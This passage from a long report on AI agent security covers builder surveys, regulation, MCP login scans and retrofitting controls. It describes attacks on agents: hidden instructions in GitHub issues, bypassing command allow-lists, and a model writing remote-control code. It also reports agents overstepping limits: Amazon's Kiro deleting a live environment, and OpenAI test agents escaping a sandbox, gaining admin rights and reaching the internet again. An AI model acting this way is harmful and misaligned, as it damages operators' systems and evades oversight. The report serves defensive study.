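- One gave the agent the same permissions as its user, though it reported that agents could get around this when permissions conflicted.

In the survey, 68% of agents took no more than ten steps before a person intervened, and 52% mainly served the organisation's own employees. Teams said they often released agents internally first, because mistakes there did less harm and a colleague could step in.

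Teams don't always build functions first and controls later. Read-only access is a structural control, even if an agent's builders chose it to avoid mistakes and never drew up a threat model. However, controls chosen for reliability can leave security gaps. A read-only agent can't delete orders, but it can still disclose them if it can send messages. An agent that serves only employees can still read an email from a stranger. These gaps are likely to matter more as a team adds tools or opens the agent to customers.

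Pan and colleagues recruited most participants through their own networks and events about agents. They studied only systems that had reached a pilot or production, so the sample leaves out projects that failed earlier, including any that failed because of weak security.

Published code gives a view that doesn't depend on what developers say. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub. They looked for these kinds of tests:

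| Tests in the project | Share of 157 projects |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial exercises | 49.7% |
| Tests with prompt injection or similar attacks | 5.1% |

The last row covers only eight projects. In 45 projects, the reviewers found a way for untrusted text to influence a later action, and 44 of those projects had no prompt injection tests. Basic controls were much more common than these tests. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run privileged commands on the host computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation and 103 had some form of isolation.

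A control may not cover every route to an action. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, can take similar actions through a command line, a browser, file tools and MCP servers, so a check on one route may not apply to another.

Dai and colleagues recorded only what was visible in the code and documents, so they may have missed private tests that never appear in a company's public code. They didn't test whether any control worked or measure how closely the reviewers agreed. Because they studied a snapshot from May 2026, they can't show whether the controls came before or after the functions. The low number of prompt injection tests fits the idea that teams secure functions less thoroughly than they build them, but it doesn't prove it.

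### How often organisations check before deployment

For organisations that buy or adopt AI tools, World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) has figures on security checks. The share of organisations with a process to assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in the 2025 survey to 64% in the 2026 one. In 2026:

- 40% reviewed the tools periodically
- 24% made a single assessment
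- about a third had no process to check security before deployment

The increase is large, even if some of it comes from differences between the people surveyed each year. The one-time assessments are a weaker sign of progress, because an agent can gain new tools and permissions soon afterward.

According to AB magazine, the 2026 survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, including executives, academics and public-sector security leaders. The World Economic Forum wrote the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. The figures cover all AI tools, including plain chatbots as well as agents. An organisation could count a short supplier questionnaire as an assessment, so 64% is probably well above the share that produces a written threat model.

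### Rules that push the other way

If builders neglect controls because other people bear the losses from failures, lawmakers can make the builders bear them. In *Security Economics*, his later account of the field, Anderson reported that the field's research had started to have a significant impact on policy. The IBM interviews also suggest that legal consequences can raise a risk's priority. So far, binding law applies to some agents, and nearly all are covered by non-binding advice.

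| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | Timing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A security risk assessment that guides a product from planning to maintenance | Reporting from 11 September 2026, other main duties from 11 December 2027 | Binding, with fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems that resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Binding, with fines |
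| ETSI's baseline for AI security | Threat modelling by developers and operators, with regular updates | Already published | Voluntary |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | A gradual start with low-risk tasks and limited access | Published in spring 2026 | Advice |
| Practices from NIST, CISA and NSA | Preparation for incidents with agents, and a response to them | Published in October 2026 | Voluntary |

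The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring a threat model before release. It covers software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. A manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and take the result into account at every stage from planning to maintenance. The product must be released with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

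The reporting duties apply first. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

The Act leaves gaps for agents. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 need to meet the design requirements only if their makers substantially modify them after that date. A company that runs an agent purely as an online service may fall outside the Act, and so would the shop, which built its agent for its own use and doesn't sell it. Makers of most ordinary products can also assess their own compliance. Anderson had already warned about a similar arrangement, in which vendors paid for their own security evaluations and could choose the most lenient evaluator.

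Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year moved it to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A shop's agent that answers email and refunds broken items wouldn't normally count as high-risk. Data protection law still applies to the shop's customer records, but it doesn't specify how to restrict the agent's tools.

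ETSI, a European standards body, is more specific about the process in its baseline. It asks developers and operators to model threats, including attacks particular to AI, and to do so again when they add or change a setting. The baseline is voluntary, but a customer could require it in a contract.

In the US, NIST has so far mainly gathered views and given advice on agents. Its request for information and its summary of the replies imposed no requirements. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices in October 2026. They cover preparing for incidents with agents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. An organisation could follow all ten and still release an agent with far too much authority, though preparing for an incident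 might lead it to notice this.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guide from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners, deals more directly with what to do before deployment. The guide makes over 100 recommendations in 30 pages, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, lists its advice for every stage from design to operation, including continuous assessment against "evolving threat models". The agencies want organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

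Following the recommendations would mean not rushing to release, but they are voluntary. Mondaq advises companies to consider them alongside their other business priorities and the pace of innovation. The IBM developers cited much the same pressures as reasons for putting controls off.

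## What agent builders and security specialists each know

Some teams have enough time and money to work on security before release and still leave serious gaps, because nobody on the project knows everything the job requires. The developer of the shop's agent knows what goes into the prompt, how the model responds to different instructions and what customers usually ask for. A security specialist knows how attackers work, how to limit what a password gives access to and how to isolate a program. Either of them could easily miss that a delivery note might lead to a refund.

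The specialists' side of this gap gets less attention. David C writes that many security professionals with experience of web applications assume that prompt injection is much like SQL injection. He bases this on his own conversations, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. Someone who expects an equivalent of the parameterised query may consider the problem solved once the team has installed a product. David C wants security teams, and whoever is responsible for the risk, to understand that no product will remove it completely. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

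Specialists can also know too little about the product. For *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (2021), Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues placed a researcher in a software company for eight months. One engineer there had a strong security background and had been on the team for over a year and a half. He could identify risks and suggest secure designs, but he didn't know the product's finer details, so his solutions didn't always fit.

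### Two penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues describe two tests their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products. Most earlier research had looked at open-source agents. Proprietary agents might have been safer, because companies often have stricter coding standards and formal security reviews.

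The first product is an assistant that helps developers fix bugs on GitHub, where anyone who can view a project can usually report a problem with it. When the project's owner adds a special tag to a report, the assistant copies the project's code to its own server and looks for the cause. It can browse files, run a limited set of commands, and propose a fix for a developer to approve.

The testers began with a short threat model. It covered two kinds of attacker, someone who could only write reports and someone who could also change a project's code. The attacker's target could be another person's project or the server that ran the assistant. The testers then found several weaknesses that someone who could only write reports could exploit:

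- If a report contradicted the code, the assistant often believed the report, so a made-up error message could influence the correction it proposed.
- A report could contain instructions that people didn't see on the page but the assistant read.
- The assistant gave detailed replies even when an attack failed. An attacker could practise on a project of their own and then move on to a more valuable one.
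- The testers could run their own commands on the server. From there they could connect to outside computers and reach storage that held copies of other projects.

The second product is a platform where customers can build their own agents, run Python code and write new tools. The platform's developers had imposed few restrictions because they saw it as a place to experiment, and they expected customers to add safeguards before putting an agent into production.

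The testers asked the model for code that would give them remote control of the server. It identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also let them run code without involving the model, so training the model to refuse more often would not have prevented this. On the server they found certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files also remained there between sessions, so one customer might be able to read another's data.

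### Why the teams thought they were safe

After the tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked the development teams what protection they had put in place. The teams had relied on three beliefs that would have sounded reasonable in a design meeting.

The GitHub assistant's developers said that anyone who tagged a report was consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But the assistant receives the report's raw text, including parts that GitHub's formatting hides from people, and users couldn't consent to instructions they couldn't see. They also tagged the report before the assistant had chosen any actions. By the time a developer reviewed the proposed correction, the commands had already run on the server.

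A team needs to know both that attackers hide text and that the model reads the raw version to recognise this problem. The shop would have the same problem if an employee glanced at an email and clicked a button to let the agent deal with it. Approving a specific £80 refund is safer, because the employee can see what the agent is about to do.

The GitHub team also trusted its list of permitted commands. The list included commands that the assistant often needed in benchmark tests and excluded those the team considered dangerous. However, some ordinary commands have little-known features that can start other programs, and an attacker could attach a banned command to a permitted one. The list resembled a structural control because it ran in code outside the model, but it worked by comparing text with known patterns, so attackers could get around it as they can a filter.

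The team had based its list of commands on what it knew best, which was what the assistant needed for its work. A security specialist would probably have asked what else each command could do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a tool that can only search files, which would have avoided much of the problem.

The third belief was that the existing cloud infrastructure was secure enough, since it had already hosted other applications and had logging and monitoring. Those applications offered a fixed set of functions, but an agent can write and run new code in response to a stranger's text. The monitoring didn't flag the attacks because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. The logs didn't always record the steps that led the agent to an action, which would have made an incident hard to explain.

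Asking the people who ran the infrastructure might not have corrected this belief, because their monitoring relied on a similar assumption about where attacks come from. They would have needed someone to explain that the agent could act like an insider who takes orders from outsiders.

Two tests can't show how common these beliefs are, and Eykholt and colleagues don't explain how they chose the products. They reported the weaknesses to those responsible but give no results from retesting after repairs.

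One study examined the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp, to judge whether agents had become safer since 2025. OpenClaw had many more defences than earlier agents, including lists of who could contact it, isolated environments for tools and scans of add-ons. But its main session ran outside the isolated environment by default and usually had all of the user's privileges. In theory, a hidden instruction in a file or web page could make the agent change its own settings and turn off its defences. Its permission rules also applied at several levels and could override one another, so a user could easily weaken them by mistake.

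Eykholt and colleagues judge OpenClaw "still vulnerable" and attribute the weakness to letting an agent act as its user. This is a useful finding about one influential agent, but it isn't a before-and-after measurement, because OpenClaw is a different kind of product and they didn't retest the two from 2025.

### Teams that do think about security

Developers may care more about security than the penetration tests suggest. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 26 professionals from 15 companies about ordinary software in fields such as insurance, logistics and car manufacturing. The interviews contradicted a common assumption among the security researchers consulted beforehand, that companies don't use security by design (considering security from the start).

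| Theme | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company tries to follow security by design | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary developers build the security features | 23 | 0 | 3 |
| Security matters, but less than functionality | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| The company relies on the secure practices of frameworks and service providers | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Projects usually start without security requirements | 19 | 0 | 7 |
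| Non-experts lack basic security knowledge | 18 | 0 | 8 |
| The company uses threat modelling | 17 | 8 | 1 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because few companies had a specific process for security by design. Threat modelling was often informal, and only five participants, all in regulated industries, mentioned formal methods based on models of the system. Still, most of these companies were making some effort. Like the agent developers Lee and colleagues interviewed, they had to balance security against other priorities, in their case mainly the functions customers wanted.

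Many participants didn't know the three basic security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Developers were often unsure how someone might get around a feature they had built, and one architect said they didn't know "what the attackers do". Security engineers with deep expertise came up in only four interviews.

Sixteen participants said companies choose security features based on their own experience or that of competitors. This works reasonably well for a system that resembles the last one, but it is a poor guide to a company's first agent. Participants most often named logins, encryption and permissions. At most one named isolation for running code, which both products at IBM lacked. Some may have considered isolation part of the infrastructure rather than a feature, so this is only weak evidence that they overlooked it.

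These findings are all self-reported. Hermann and colleagues had no access to the projects, and participants may have been reluctant to admit to bad habits.

### Security after the code is written

Developers increasingly write software with AI coding assistants, and this may change when they think about security. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers and then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini CLI. Each chose a task, such as letting users update their profiles or fixing a bug that mixed up people's uploaded files. The researchers did not mention security in the instructions.

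None of the 14 asked for security measures in their first prompt, although many had just discussed security risks in the interview. (One passage in the paper gives the number as 12 of 14.) Only two found security problems that weren't mentioned in the task. One noticed that the profile code didn't check the user number sent with a request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other finished the task and asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and the assistant mentioned attacks that flood a service with traffic. The two had entered the profession at different times, and experience didn't predict who would do well.

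Bappy and colleagues conclude that assistants lead developers to react to security problems when reviewing code instead of preventing them while writing it. Developers in the sessions did leave security until later, but nobody did the same tasks without an assistant, so we can't tell whether the assistant caused this. In the interviews by Hermann and colleagues, most participants said projects started without security requirements anyway. The setting may also have mattered, since one developer was satisfied with his result but said he wouldn't have been in his actual job. The sessions used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

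Asking an assistant for "secure" code may not be enough. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that models tend to put function first and that better results required exact instructions, such as how to protect stored passwords. Most developers don't have the experience to give such instructions. A shop owner who asks for a refund tool may therefore get one without a daily limit, unless they know to ask for a limit.

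### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Many developers have little expert help with security. In *Worrisome Patterns in Developers* (2021), a survey about cryptography, 71% of companies had no security consultant on the team and 57% of respondents received no security training at work. The most knowledgeable developers reported somewhat more of this support. Support may improve knowledge, or companies with knowledgeable developers may also spend more on support.

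One remedy is to put a security specialist in the product team. Tuladhar and colleagues studied a company where security practices improved over eight months, and they attribute this largely to engineers seeing how security applied to their own product. The security-trained engineer helped by reviewing colleagues' code. In one review he questioned the use of an encryption library, and the team then found that the mistake could have made the product run out of memory.

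A tool without this kind of help worked less well. At management's request, the team installed a scanner for known weaknesses in outside code. The scanner found so many that developers couldn't merge their work, so they turned it off by default and created a task to deal with the weaknesses later.

Outside experts may have less lasting influence. *Can security become a routine?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2017) followed a development group after consultants had tested its product and trained its staff. The group understood security better and dealt with the reported vulnerabilities, but it kept developing new features in the same way. The two cases suggest that it helps if the expert stays. However, each involved a single organisation, and two months before the researcher arrived at the company Tuladhar and colleagues studied, management had ordered the team to take security more seriously.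 Neither study counted vulnerabilities before and after.

Companies can instead train some of their own developers as security contacts who advise the others. More than half of the people Hermann and colleagues interviewed described developers specialising in this way. Training them costs less than hiring specialists, and they already know the product. For an agent, they would also need to learn about prompt injection. David C says many, but not all, courses on building AI systems cover it.

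*Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, by Weir, Migues and Williams, analysed 322 assessments of security practices at 211 companies between 2008 and 2020. All the companies had a central security group and many were large, but the median number of security contacts was zero. The top tenth of companies had 78 or more. Many companies created or abandoned their network of contacts between assessments. The abstract says the results validate the value of such contacts, but this overstates the evidence because the assessments recorded which security activities companies had adopted, not whether their software had fewer flaws.

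There is also some evidence that short workshops help. Weir, Blair and colleagues report that a team can significantly improve its software security with less than two days of a facilitator's time and half a day of its own, and they describe the case of one commercial team. *How far are German companies in improving security through static program analysis* (2022) summarises a larger trial by Weir and others, in which eight teams took part in workshops and training over four months. The organisers reported that this helped even teams without security experts. For a business as small as the shop, spending half a day with a specialist going through each row of the tool table is probably more realistic than hiring a permanent security engineer.

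Teaching people more won't help if they don't use what they know. Tuladhar and colleagues saw engineers propose solutions to security problems and then not apply them. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy with 84 students in 14 teams. Some teams earned bonus points for improving their results on automatic security scans, while the others were graded the same way but without the bonus. The teams with the bonus had significantly fewer security issues relative to the size of their code. This is the only controlled comparison among these team-level remedies, but it tested incentives, not expertise. The teams may have learned mainly to pass the scans, which would not detect a missing limit on a refund tool.

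Shared templates and checklists could spread good habits with less effort. Several developers in Bappy and colleagues' study had created their own, such as a settings file that restricted what the assistant could do. Bappy and colleagues recommend that organisations share these methods but didn't test whether sharing works. They cite an experiment by Serafini and others in which security prompts and guidelines made developers less likely to use insecure code from an assistant. This supports well-timed reminders, although the experiment used prepared answers in an artificial setting.

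Platforms with safe defaults leave each developer the least security work to do. David C points out that better defaults helped make SQL injection rare, and most people Hermann and colleagues interviewed already relied on their frameworks for secure practices. The second product that IBM tested shows the danger of a platform leaving protection to its customers. OpenClaw shows that a defence also has to be on by default to protect people who never look at the settings.

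Eykholt and colleagues therefore want researchers to provide ready-made isolated environments that a developer can add with a simple command, without being an expert in prompt injection. They haven't measured how well this would work, and none of the studies of team-level remedies followed people who were building agents. A safe default environment would have made both of the IBM products much harder to exploit. It would help the shop less, because the shop's agent needs the refund tool and could misuse it even inside a perfectly isolated environment. Someone who knows the business still has to decide how much the agent may refund.

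## Adding controls to an agent already in use

Suppose the shop's owner skipped most of these controls and released the agent in a hurry. Six months later it has handled about 7,300 emails, and it still uses the website's database password, as do the monthly accounts, a script that prints delivery labels and a weekly sales summary. Anyone with the password can read, change or delete any record. The owner now wants each workflow to have only the access it needs, and the shop has to stay open while a developer makes the change.

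The developer can set the £300 daily refund limit on the first morning, because only the payments service has to change. The rest takes weeks:

1. Find every agent, program and person that uses the password.
2. Learn which permissions each of them uses.
3. Give each workflow its own account.
4. Narrow the agent's tools.
5. Test for tasks that no longer work.
6. Move staff and programs over.
7. Withdraw the old password.

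### Finding out what depends on the password

In *Inheriting the Receipts*, Brockway (2026) advises companies to start by listing their AI tools, the identities that call those tools and the data that leaves the company. This is a consultant's advice without measurements, but the reasoning is sound. Staff install browser extensions and build agents without telling the security team, so someone has to look for them. In the shop, an employee might have connected the agent to a wholesaler's MCP server to check stock.

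The developer can't find out what that connection can do from a public directory. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected the records of all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. None of the records listed the server's tools, because the registry's format has no field for them. The developer has to query the server directly, and query it again later. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed a registry for 89 days and found that rechecking servers based on how much they had changed before left too many out-of-date descriptions unchecked.

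To learn which permissions each workflow uses, the developer logs every database query for a month, but all five workflows appear in the log under the same name. *MCP Security*, by the security company TrendAI, describes this problem in MCP servers that reach a database with one built-in credential. Every user of such a server gets the same access, and nobody can trace an action to a person. The developer may be able to tell the shop's workflows apart by the computer each query came from. But if nobody logged queries during the first six months, the developer can't recover that record.

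A month of logging can also miss rare jobs. It has a one-in-three chance of including a job that runs every 90 days and about an 8% chance of including a yearly one. If the developer removes every permission that doesn't appear in the log, a yearly job such as filing a tax return could fail the next time it runs. The log can also make theft look like normal use. If a thief has already been downloading addresses, a list of permissions copied from the log would allow the downloads to continue. It is safer to ask staff what each workflow is for and use the log to check their answers.

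A filter on incoming email requires none of this work, which makes it very attractive to an owner who has just had a fright.

### Splitting the password and narrowing the tools

The developer creates an account for each workflow while the old password still works. For agents, Brockway recommends credentials that expire when a task ends and a record of who authorised each tool call. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) also recommend limiting access to each user's own permissions and sending every call through a single gateway. All three work for technology companies, including MintMCP, so they may have a commercial interest in products that provide these controls.

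Splitting a credential may not limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. If nobody is sure which permissions the accounts workflow needs, the simplest choice is to copy the old ones to every new credential. The log then shows which workflow did what, but a hijacked agent can still delete every order. An outside service may also offer only one kind of key, in which case the shop would need to keep the key in its own gateway and write the narrower rules there.

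Next, the developer replaces the tool that runs any query with one that takes an order number. This can break instructions that rely on the old tool, such as "if there is no order number, search by surname". An agent may also respond to a blocked operation by trying a different approach, as Errico and colleagues warn. The shop's agent can read every message in the support mailbox, so it might look for a customer's address there instead. The developer therefore needs to check what the remaining tools can reach before considering the data protected.

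An approval prompt leaves the agent with its broad tools, so it doesn't risk breaking anything, but it protects the shop only while the owner reads the requests carefully.

### Testing, moving people over and withdrawing the password

The developer can test the new version by running past emails through it on a copy of the database, with payments in test mode, and comparing the results with the old version's. Each email should go through several times, because the model may take different steps each time. A random sample can leave out uncommon tasks. If 1% of emails involve a certain task, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them (0.99^200), so staff should add examples of uncommon tasks by hand.

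Some failures produce no error message. For example, an agent that can't find an order may tell the customer that the order doesn't exist. To catch these failures, somebody who knows the orders has to read a sample of the replies.

After six months, staff have probably found unplanned uses for the agent, perhaps correcting a misspelt address or merging two orders, which work only because the password allows everything. The new version seems worse to them because they immediately lose a useful function in return for protection against something that may never happen. If the developer ignores this, someone may keep the old password in a spreadsheet and continue using it. A narrow tool for correcting addresses would probably do more to win staff over than an explanation of least privilege.

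It makes sense to move one workflow at a time, starting with one whose failure would be obvious and harmless. The label script is a good candidate because staff would notice missing labels the same morning.

The developer changes the old password last. They can first disable it for an hour at a quiet time, see what fails, and restore it if necessary. Until the developer changes it permanently, the shop has five new credentials, but the old one still gives access to everything. Stopping before this step is tempting because every workflow is running and the change can cause new problems, but the team would gain very little protection despite having done nearly all the work.

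Changing the password disables every copy of it, including ones the developer forgot. Such copies are likely. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* analysed the source code of over 19,000 MCP servers and found that 48% included a recommendation to keep secrets in plain configuration files, which people can easily copy to a laptop or a backup. But changing the password doesn't recover data that someone has already copied, such as a customer list taken in May, and without a log the owner may never find out it was taken.

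### What a late start makes easier

Six months of use also gives the developer information that nobody had before release. The payments record shows how much the shop refunds on a normal day, and the owner can use that to set a spending limit. The query log, checked with staff, shows which parts of a customer's record the agent needs to answer an email. The past emails are a better test set than invented ones because they contain customers' real mistakes and odd requests.

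An incident can provide even more specific information. If a delivery note triggered a false refund, the shop knows that delivery notes need attention, and staff may accept restrictions they opposed a week earlier. But the team may fix only what went wrong, for example by filtering delivery notes while the agent still reads product reviews and has the same password and refund tool.

A filter or approval prompt can be a sensible temporary measure while the developer splits the password. It can also make the remaining work look less urgent, because the owner can point to a visible change. This is less likely if a date for withdrawing the password is set before the filter is installed.

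### How MCP gained its login rules

MCP also went through a retrofit, on a much larger scale. Its designers originally intended it for one AI application talking to a program on the same computer, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol. People then began to put MCP servers on the internet, where strangers could reach them.

The main control added to the Model Context Protocol was OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account with a limited token instead of their password. A separate authorisation server logs the user in and issues the token. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the protocol's authentication rules from the first release, which required no login, to November 2025. The protocol's change record for March 2025 confirms the first addition,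 and later records cover June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026.

| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required login |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must specify which server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for another |
| November 2025 | Users can grant further permissions step by step, and clients get a new recommended way to identify themselves |
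| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer named in a login response, and must not reuse credentials with a different authorisation server |

Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory for web-based logins from March 2025, while Errico and colleagues call authentication optional. Both can be right, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification sets rules for a login but lets a server's owner do without one. Adding a login takes more than installing an update. The November 2025 specification leaves the workings of the authorisation server out of its scope, so the owner has to build or find one. Companies that already have a central login system now have an easier option, because the MCP blog lists a stable extension that lets them manage access to MCP servers through that system.

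Changing the protocol gets harder as more programs depend on it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP software kits, though one project can account for many downloads. Under a rule adopted in July 2026, features must stay available for at least twelve months after they are deprecated. The foundation expected most servers that only look things up to need modest changes for that month's protocol revision, but advised a wider review of servers that rely on sessions or long-running workflows. Old methods also persist without such a rule. In a later scan, TrendAI found that 1,227 of 1,467 exposed servers used a connection method that was replaced in the protocol in March 2025.

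### What the scans counted

Several groups have scanned the internet for MCP servers, but they counted different sets of servers. The TrendAI scans counted servers without a login. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-mapping company Censys, covers servers that answered its scanner without one. Zhou and colleagues also counted servers that required a login. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources but did not test servers that answered the opening request with an authentication error.

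| Scan | Servers that require a login | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrendAI, 2025, and TrendAI, update | Left out | 492 exposed servers, then 1,467 |
| Censys, April 2026 | Left out | 12,520 exposed services |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | Included | Of 7,973 servers, 40.55% had no login, 29.00% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth |
| Padilla, July 2026 | Left out if they refused the opening request | Of 414 servers, 91.8% had no OAuth |

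The tripling in TrendAI's count doesn't show that owners were neglecting logins more than before. If the total number of public servers had risen from 1,000 to 5,000 between the two scans, for example, the share without a login would have fallen from 49% to 29%. Censys' count passed 21,000 by 6 May, but the company had only started collecting the data on 24 April, so some of the increase probably came from finding servers that already existed.

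Leaving out servers that refused the opening request could explain the whole difference between Padilla's 91.8% and the 69.55% without OAuth in Zhou and colleagues' data. Suppose four-fifths of the OAuth servers in Zhou and colleagues' data had refused that request and all the other servers had answered. Leaving out the refusals would have raised 69.55% to about 92%. Servers without OAuth may also still require a login. In Padilla's third run, 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, let anyone use their tools without a credential.

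In a study from May 2026, just over a year after OAuth was added to the MCP specification, Zhou and colleagues reported that about three in ten of the servers they found used it. This is the best available estimate of adoption, but it could be too low, because they kept only servers that gave a valid MCP reply and may have missed some well-protected ones. They also measured only once, so they can't show whether the share was rising.

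Even repeated scans may not show whether owners add logins to existing servers. Padilla found that 193 of the 464 servers in the third run were gone three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review, though a scan can't show why a server went offline. If servers come and go this quickly, two scans a year apart could cover mostly different servers, and any rise in the share with logins might come entirely from new servers that had them from the start. Distinguishing new servers from retrofitted ones would require tracking the same servers over time, which none of these scans did for more than a few days.

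A server can use a version of the protocol that supports logins without requiring them. In Censys' data, 89.4% of the exposed services reported the March 2025 version, which introduced OAuth, yet they still responded to a scanner that had not logged in. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that nearly all the servers it found used the original version, and gives this as part of the reason logins were missing. Client and server agree on a version when they connect, so the two companies may have got different results because their scanners asked for different versions.

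Many open servers probably do little harm. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of those without a login, and most were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to over 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal. Wiz, a cloud security company, found that about 42% of exposed servers returned real data when it called a tool. Bloomberry (2026) found a payments provider's server with no login and a tool called `create_refund`. The name doesn't prove that the tool worked, but the same mistake in the shop would let strangers issue refunds without fooling the model.

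A login doesn't stop a hijacked agent that has permission to connect, and logins often have flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in each server. Many of the flaws could expose sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account. The sample was not random, because the researchers selected servers with dynamic client registration, which lets a program that is new to a server register itself. They also excluded 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may have been better protected.

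Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers tested. The protocol had recommended this method in March 2025, as part of the original retrofit. It gave priority to another method in November 2025 and deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026. Dynamic registration remains available for authorisation servers that don't support the replacement.

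## What was fixed after incidents, and whether it held

Incident reports can show how a single system was repaired over several rounds, which a scan of MCP servers can't. Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had agent incidents that became public in 2026. The useful questions about each incident are what the agent could reach, which control was missing, whether threat modelling would plausibly have revealed the gap, what the company added, and what happened next.

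A fix holds in the narrow sense if nobody exploits the same weakness again, and in the wide sense if the same kind of harm doesn't happen again by any route. If the shop filters delivery notes and a product review then triggers a false refund, the fix has held only in the narrow sense.

### Missing approvals at Amazon and Meta

*AI Agents in Production* (Bonner, 2026) reviews two incidents that involved no attacker. In December 2025, according to press reports, Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage of a service that shows cloud customers their costs. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro change the live system without a colleague's approval. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment to solve a problem.

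Kiro had a human engineer's permissions, but not the approval step that would normally apply to one. A threat model would plausibly have revealed this, because the last column of the tool table, which covers whether an action can be undone, is meant to catch actions like this deletion. Amazon already had the approval rule and only needed to apply it to the agent. The company publicly called its incidents user errors, but Bonner replies that the distinction hardly matters if agents get an engineer's access without an engineer's controls.

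In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent for technical help, and acting on its answer exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. Meta said that nobody mishandled user data and that a person could have given the same bad advice.

Bonner attributes both incidents to misconfiguration and excessive permissions, and recommends least privilege and human approval for risky actions. This fits the Amazon incident better than the one at Meta, where the agent gave advice and the harm came when someone followed it. Narrower permissions for the agent might not have helped there. It would have been more useful to review any change to who can see sensitive data, whether a person or an agent suggested it.

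Bonner, whose employer HiddenLayer sells AI security, explains what companies should add but doesn't say what Amazon and Meta added. The two cases can therefore help identify which controls were missing, but they don't provide enough information to judge the fixes.

### OpenAI's first repair

OpenAI has published far more about its case. According to its technical report of August 2026, the company was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to have no internet access. It also switched off some of the safeguards its customers get, to measure the models' full ability.

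The agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach a shared internal server called Artifactory, which supplied software packages. Many of the workloads used the same credential for it. This server became the agents' way out:

- **26 May:** Agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent with internet access it wasn't supposed to have.
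- **26 June:** Agents gained administrator rights on the server.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5–6 July:** After the server failed under the load, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted which requests agents could make.
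- **7 July:** The tests resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again, through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

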